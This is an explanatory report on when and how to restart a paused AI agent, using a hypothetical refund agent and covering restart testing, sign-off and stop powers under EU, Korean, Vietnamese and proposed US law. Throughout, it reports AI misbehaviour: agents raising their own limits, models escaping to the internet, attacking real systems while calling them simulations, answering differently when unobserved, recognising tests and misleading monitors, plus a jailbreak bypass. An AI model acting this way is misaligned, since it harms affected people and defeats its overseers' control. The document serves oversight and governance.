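Time off changes nothing in an agent. If the refund agent comes back after two weeks with the same model, instructions, memory and permissions, it will go on making the same mistakes. Something has to change before the shop restarts it, and the right change depends on the cause:

| Why the refund agent failed | What has to change |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model reads the refund policy differently | The shop returns to the earlier version |
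| The memory contains a false note about a customer | The shop deletes the note or clears the memory |
| The order database returns the wrong date | The shop repairs the tool |
| The agent raised its own refund limit | The shop removes its permission to change limits |
| The model learned in training to get around blocks | The AI developer retrains the model, or the shop chooses another |

Clearing the agent's memory may delete the limits on what the agent may do along with the false note. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, cites an OpenAI report about an agent that lost its context partway through a task. The agent then took up an unrelated malicious e-mail task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the harness reload the agent's task and permissions after every context reset,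 before the agent can use a tool again.

Retraining may not stop an agent from misbehaving either. An OpenAI model in training reached the internet in September 2026, although training already penalised that behaviour. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company said it would not resume training that model and would start a new run.

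Sometimes nobody can find the cause of an agent's misbehavior. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning that had led the model to treat the real internet as a simulation, and found no single root cause. An operator who can't match a repair to the fault should bring the agent back only with permissions so narrow that the same failure would do little harm.

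The operator also needs to know when the fault began. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, about three months before the earliest one it had known about. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If the refund shop looked only at the week of the alarm, it might blame a recent change for a fault that had been there since spring.

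### Replaying the failed cases

After the repair, the shop should rerun the requests the agent got wrong, with the payment tool disconnected. One correct answer to each is weak evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. OpenAI replayed old cases before it brought back its long-running model, and notes that a replay won't always reproduce the original misbehaviour. The rebuilt environment also never quite matches the original.

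An unreleased Anthropic model called off its own attack on a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

The shop should therefore replay each case many times with the old settings, to learn how often the agent fails, and then many times with the new ones. If the old agent failed in 30% of replays, ten clean replays in a row would be good evidence that the repair worked, because they would happen only about 3% of the time if it had changed nothing. If the old agent failed in only 5%, ten clean replays would happen about 60% of the time without any repair, and the shop would need about 60 in a row for good evidence.

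The final test also needs cases that the repair wasn't designed around. If staff add an instruction about forged photographs of kettles, the agent may reject those and still accept a forged photograph of a toaster. Staff could set aside half the failed cases during the repair and use them only for the final test.

Some tests should check what the agent does after its action is rejected. In one OpenAI test, an automated reviewer has just rejected the model's action. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weakness in the reviewer's settings. OpenAI's Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. The refund shop could reject a $400 refund and see whether the agent proposes five $80 refunds instead.

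### Returning the work in stages

An agent that passes the replays can run beside the fallback without affecting customers, which engineers call running in shadow. The clerks keep deciding every request. The agent receives the same requests, and the harness records what the agent would have paid but sends no money. When the agent and a clerk disagree, a second clerk checks who was right, because the first clerk may have made the mistake.

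A shadow run costs little extra while the clerks are still there, but it can't reveal everything. An agent that sometimes pays twice and reverses the duplicates in the evening would have nothing to reverse. The shop can find such faults only by giving the agent some real work:

| Stage | Requests the agent decides per hour | Clerks needed for the rest | Loss if it is wrong every time for an hour |
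|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shadow run | 0 | 10 | $0 |
| 5% of requests | 15 | 10 | $600 |
| 25% of requests | 75 | 8 | $3,000 |
| All requests | 300 | 0 | $12,000 |

The shop should choose at random which requests the agent gets, for example by the last two digits of the order number. If the clerks passed on only the easy requests, good results would be little evidence that the agent can handle the hard ones.

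Before each stage, the shop should write down what would stop the agent again. One forbidden act would be enough, and so would too many mistakes. At the 5% stage, clerks could check all 360 of the agent's daily decisions, and the control chart's method would put the limit at 16 mistakes a day. A written limit prevents a manager who finds 18 mistakes from raising it to 20 that afternoon.

Operators also need to test the stop command before they give the agent more power. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion article for network operators, Tsipursky proposes giving a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued account update and a queued message to a supplier. Someone withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Staff then check independently that the queued actions stopped, that the credentials no longer work and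 that the logs recorded what happened. If the test fails, the operator fixes the problem before widening the agent's permissions.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI assessed each research job separately before letting it resume. It also tested its safeguards on smaller training runs before restarting the largest run on 28 August. About three weeks later, a model in training reached the internet. Smaller runs can reveal a gap in the safeguards only if they happen to encounter it.

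### How many clean cases are enough?

The shop can check the agent's ordinary error rate with a day's sample of 400 decisions, as it does for its control chart. A rare but serious fault, such as sending one customer's records to another, takes far longer to rule out.

Suppose the agent commits the serious fault with probability *p* on each request. The chance that it handles *n* independent requests without the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if the shop sees no faults in *n* independent requests, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*.

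The shop needs about 30,000 clean cases to show that the fault occurs less than once in 10,000 refunds. A shadow run on every request would provide them in just over four days. At the 5% stage, with 360 live requests a day, collecting them would take 83 days. If the fault appeared once, the shop would need about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim, but it should instead stop, find the cause and start a new count.

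Even a clean result may not be enough. At 7,200 requests a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would happen about five times a week. To show that it occurs less than once in a million, the shop would need three million clean cases, or 417 days of full traffic. If one leak would cost $2 million, the shop shouldn't put the agent back to work without that evidence, but it can't wait that long to get it. The shop would do better to remove the agent's access to any records it doesn't need.

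The 3/*n* rule also assumes that someone would notice each failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, the shop needs 60,000 cases instead of 30,000. If reviewers miss about 86%, as people did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, it needs about 220,000, or a month of full traffic. The rule works best for faults that software can detect reliably, such as a message sent to an address that doesn't belong to the customer.

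The cases must also resemble the agent's future work. Suppose the agent mishandles gift receipts, which hardly anyone sends in September. Thirty thousand clean requests that month would be almost no evidence of how the agent will do in January. If the shop edits the instructions after 20,000 clean cases, it has to start counting again, because the agent handled those cases under the old instructions. A new model version also restarts the count, so the shop should ask the AI developer to keep the version fixed during the trial.

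### Agents that recognise a test

A bigger difficulty is that the agent may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive model might detect that it was being evaluated and "play along" until it could evade the checks.

This would weaken the refund shop's evidence. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the trial cases as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 3,000 of its 30,000 clean cases show how it normally behaves, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, or about seven failures a day. If it recognises every case, the trial gives no evidence of its normal behaviour. The shop has no simple way to find out how many cases the agent recognised.

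Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulation of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, but only after saying that their environment was simulated. They were right, so they might be more careful with real systems. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

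The 30% still matters, because Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation during the original incident, when it was attacking real computers. Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

An agent's answers can also depend on who it thinks will see them. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 after the incident about the harm it might have done, the model was more willing to admit to some if told that no outside observer would see its answer. An operator that interviews its agent before a restart should therefore give the answers little weight. The agent's written reasoning can mislead software too. One of Anthropic's new monitors reads that reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

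The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by using real work. In the shutdown study by Biyani and colleagues, recordings of real developers' work were much harder to identify as tests than the standard tasks. A shadow run on customers' actual requests should also be hard to recognise, unless the disconnected payment tool gives it away, for instance by answering faster than the real one. The live stages produce evidence more slowly, but it is probably the most trustworthy evidence the shop can get, because there is no test to recognise. A cap on each refund limits the cost.

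### Who signs for the restart

Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is enough. The refund manager wants the agent back because each day of the pause costs $6,000 in clerks' wages, but if the restart goes wrong, much of the harm may fall on customers. The manager knows the work best and should prepare the case for restarting, but the shop should also require a signature from someone whose budget is separate from the manager's, such as the head of fraud prevention.

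The second person needs a specific document to sign. Companies in safety-critical industries write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the refund agent, two pages might be enough to state what failed, what the shop changed, how the agent did in each test, which risks remain and what would stop the agent again.

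The signer can challenge assumptions that are written down. OpenAI had a safety case for the model that reached the internet in September. Its summary, which Zinner quotes, assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false and the second was only partly true. The monitor caught this run, but it had played down other internet requests because they returned nothing useful. The published summary doesn't cover what should happen after an alert. The automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether the run should have ended, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

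An independent signer might also judge the remaining risks differently. Before OpenAI brought back its long-running model, it gave a low severity rating to a missed case in which the model had tried, without success and for no good reason, to get into other OpenAI employees' computing environments. A security manager with no stake in the model's return might have asked for another week of work.

By August, OpenAI was working on clearer rules for who can approve a restart. After the September incident, it resumed training on 1 October, ending an 11-day pause. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments as a test. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the test had found no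 route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

That does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand.

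### Published restart criteria

A signer also needs a standard for judging the evidence, and AI developers have published very little that would help. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a Claude-assisted literature review of developers' safety frameworks and related policy research. The review found many thresholds for when a developer must act, but no numerical criteria for when it can resume. The documents typically called for risk to be "reduced to an acceptable level" without defining "acceptable".

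The post's main example is OpenAI's rule that development of a model with critical capabilities must halt until the company has specified safeguards "that would meet a Critical standard". According to the post, this is circular because OpenAI hasn't published the standard. The return of OpenAI's long-running model had the same weakness. The company reported that its new safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehaviour, but it didn't say how much more, or how much it had decided in advance to require.

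A forum post based on an AI-assisted search can't prove that no such criteria exist, and this one didn't cover ordinary operators. But Perez found a similar gap in official rules. None of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam gave a complete account of when a stopped system may resume. The EU's rules for trading algorithms do allow only a designated member of staff to restart a system after a circuit breaker trips.

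Some developers set conditions for parts of their own work. After its April freeze, Anthropic required every repaired training environment to pass a new certification before being used again. That spring it also moved some staff to security work, including about 150 product engineers, and gave each team strict criteria to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer, but Anthropic hasn't said what the criteria were. In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

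The return of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 shows how a restart can work when the fault is known. Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June, after a US government order prompted by a demonstrated way around its safeguards. It then trained a classifier to block that method and restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July. Perez praises this as a "structured reopening", which current rules almost entirely neglect. The condition for restarting was easy to check because it concerned a single known method, but meeting it gave much less assurance about methods nobody had demonstrated.

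The closest thing to a general rule in the Alignment Forum post is Alaga and Schuett's proposal that a developer meet a stricter standard to resume than the one that triggered the pause. The proposal doesn't specify how strict the standard should be for each capability, but an operator can choose its own numbers. The refund shop might pause its agent when the error rate reaches 5% and restart it only when tests show 2%. If it used 5% for both, an agent with an error rate close to 5% could be restarted and then paused again within days.

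## Who must be able to order a stop under the law?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause their systems and when to restart them. A law can take part of that decision away from a company by requiring it to build a way to stop its system, requiring it to stop the system in certain circumstances, or giving a public authority the power to order a stop.

Each of these is weak without the others. Suppose the refund shop's agent begins sending customers' records to strangers. If the law requires only an off switch, the shop can leave it unused. If the law requires only that the shop stop the agent when it sees a danger, the shop may have no switch that works. And if a regulator can order a stop but the shop never had to prepare for one, the shop may be unable to comply.

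### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains all three, though they fit together poorly. Article 14(4)(e), which covers the means, says that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must make this possible. The Act doesn't define a safe state, but for the refund agent it would presumably have to include settling half-finished refunds.

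Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the Act's word for an operator, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. For example, if a college used an agent to rank applicants and noticed that it marked down people who had missed school through illness, the college would have to stop using the agent even if it had followed the instructions exactly.

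Perez objects that the deployer decides for itself whether it has such a reason, and that the Act gives it no independent way to find out. The college can't inspect the model, so if it never compares the rankings of sick and healthy applicants, it may never learn of the problem.

Several other parties have powers or duties of their own:

| Who | What they can or must do |
|---|---|
| The deployer's overseer | Can interrupt a high-risk system |
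| The deployer | Must suspend its own use if it sees a risk |
| The provider | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules |
| The national authority | Can require correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most |
| The European Commission | Can make the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it |

No public authority can order anyone to use the stop function that Article 14 requires. The closest power is recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system already in use. A recall order can allow up to 15 working days, though the authority can set a shorter deadline. An agent as busy as the refund shop's would make about 150,000 decisions in those three weeks.

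The duty to provide a stop can also move to an organization less able to carry it out. If the college puts its own name on the agent or modifies it substantially, the college becomes the provider. The original provider must still cooperate and give the college technical access, but under the Act that help is mainly for proving that the system meets the rules.

Many agents fall outside these articles. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain other EU laws, if it helps keep such a product safe, or if its intended use is in one of eight areas, such as justice or access to education. A refund agent would probably not qualify. Classification depends on what the system is for, so the same model could be high-risk at the college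 but not at the shop.

The duties would not yet apply even to the college, because in mid-2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some types and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Emergency shutdown in Korea

Korea's older, simpler provision is Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. It lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A company that develops, uses or provides the technology must comply unless it has good cause not to.

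However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a means of shutdown. A company could therefore receive a binding request to use a switch it was never required to install, and might argue that lacking one is good cause. Since any agency can make the request, it is also unclear which should act in an emergency. The provision doesn't cover financial harm, so it wouldn't help if the refund agent were losing $288,000 a day.

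Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds little. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The law mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to do it.

According to Perez, Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more completely than any other national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall. For systems already running when the law took effect, the authorities can act on a risk of serious harm without waiting for an incident.

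### Seven of forty instruments

Perez's survey covers forty laws, standards, international agreements and corporate frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement of any of the three kinds: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law, both Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules and a Californian law. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four mostly affect a service or its use. In California, for instance, an AI company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

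The proportion depends on how Perez counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which deal with much the same problem. Counting them as one would make the proportion seven of 28. He also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving. These laws can include substantial rules on stopping a system, as the EU's kill-switch rules for trading algorithms show.

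He found that none of the seven fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or how they should handle the restart. An agent's program, model and tools may each run on a different company's computers. The EU tells these companies whom to notify, but it doesn't say in what order they should shut things down or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Only a Chinese rule partly covers preservation, by requiring providers of humanlike AI services to keep the relevant records when they restrict or stop a service over a major security threat.

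Voluntary cooperation can fill some of this gap, but it is unreliable. When the Conficker computer worm spread in late 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An operator trying to stop an agent spread across five suppliers would be in a similar position unless its contracts required the suppliers to help.

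### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American AI law gives a public authority the power to stop a running system. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report certain incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Neither law specifies what the state should do with these reports.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

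The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown order, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Loss of control also counts, and the bill defines it broadly enough to cover a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, so the Secretary could issue an order before anyone was hurt.

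The company would have to preserve the model and its activity data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary hadn't answered within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting.

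A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold earns only about $1.4 million a day from its AI, but one with $10 billion a year in revenue takes in about $27 million a day, more than the maximum fine. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during such tests. The government could argue that an agent on a third party's server is no longer part of the test, since the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the company could argue the opposite, and the question would be hard to settle during an emergency.

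Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Two weeks later he cited the recent hacks as a reason to pass it, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and in early October Perez still listed it among the proposals that had not become law. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

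### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had already shown in June 2026 that it could halt an AI model without such a law. Anthropic had released one new model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

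At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

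The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

The government cited national security but published neither the directive nor a specific finding. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a report, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could do serious harm before anyone proved that the safeguards had failed.

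Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would, as a general standard, halt almost all new releases. The bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. The statement accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

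Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because most of the public account of the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. Anthropic later trained a classifier against the method, but it may have done so because the bypass was worth fixing or only because it had to fix it to get the models back.

The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

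### Why a partial stop became a total one

A company can stop part of a service only if it can tell that part from the rest. Anthropic couldn't distinguish foreign users from Americans, so all of them lost access to the models after an order that covered only some. The refund shop would face the same problem if a regulator told it to stop paying refunds to customers in one country and its database didn't record where customers lived. The shop would have to stop all 300 decisions an hour.

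Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, this could mean collecting a vast number of identity documents, which has its own risks. Other partial stops are easier to prepare, because an operator can usually arrange to switch off one tool, one type of request or one customer without collecting identity documents.

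The choice of whom or what to block also has to fit the danger. Blocking foreigners would have left Americans free to use the jailbreak. If that was the government's worry, blocking the method would have been a better fit, and the new classifier eventually did that. Blocking by nationality made more sense if the government was worried about foreign governments getting access to a powerful model, though a determined government could probably have found an American account to use.

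The AI Kill Switch Act might not have authorised the June order. A person using a jailbreak does not obviously count as a system interfering with its own shutdown or escaping control, and nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The bill would therefore leave the government with a reason to use export controls again.

Perez proposes a different emergency power. When serious harm is imminent, a supervising agency could order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry agents' requests to interrupt a specified activity. The agency would have to give reasons for each order and limit disruption to other users. It would also specify what must happen before the activity resumes and who can certify that it has happened. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary, and the companies affected could seek a prompt review.

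These conditions would have answered several of Anthropic's complaints. They would also make the power slower to use, since an agency can't write a precise order until it knows which activity to stop. The agency would still depend largely on the developer for evidence.

### Revoking an agent's legal authority

An operator may also want to stop its agent from making deals with other companies. When a business dismisses an employee who buys for it, it ends that person's authority to place orders in its name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to end an AI agent's authority and cut off its credentials at the same time.

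Under this design, an independent registry links each agent to a person or company that answers for it. Machine-readable contracts set out what the agent may do, and the agent's credential derives from them. Any sub-agent it starts gets a credential derived from its own. Revoking the agent's authority invalidates the whole chain of credentials, and the system notifies other companies, whose software then refuses to deal with any of the agents. The system also records when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so that the parties can settle who pays for anything that happened in between.

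This would help with sub-agents that staff have forgotten, but only where the other company checks whether the agent's authority has been revoked. Suppose the refund agent also orders replacement kettles, spending $500 an hour with each of three suppliers. The shop revokes the agent's authority at noon, but a copy with a credential valid until 1 pm keeps running on a machine that staff missed.

| The supplier | What it does after noon | Orders it could accept by 8 pm |
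|---|---|---:|
| Has received the revocation | Refuses the next order | $0 |
| Checks credentials but hasn't received the revocation | Accepts orders until the credential expires | $500 |
| Never checks | Accepts orders until someone tells it to stop | $4,000 |

The shop might have to pay for the kettles too. Under the common law, a business that has presented someone as its agent can still be bound by that agent's dealings with a third party who acts in good faith and doesn't know the agent's authority has ended. Blycha and colleagues propose that companies agree by contract to check credentials. A supplier that ignored a failed check could then hardly claim that it had reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority. They accept that legislation would determine whether a registry entry counts as notice to anyone without such a contract.

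Many of the services an agent uses would never check whether it has legal authority. There was no reason for the gym's booking system in Australia to check this for a customer's agent. The agent at PocketOS found a token that didn't derive from the agent's own authority, so the token would have kept working even if that authority had been revoked.

The contracts could even delay a stop, because in this design any notice period or time allowed to fix a breach must end before the revocation takes effect. If the shop had agreed to 24 hours' notice, an agent that was always wrong could make another 7,200 decisions with full authority. The operator should therefore insist on an exception for emergencies. Blycha and colleagues do allow the operator to narrow an agent's powers where ending them would cause a large loss.

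The design is still a proposal and needs a formal threat model and empirical testing, among other work. Until suppliers adopt something like it, the shop has to revoke the keys it controls and telephone the suppliers that don't check.
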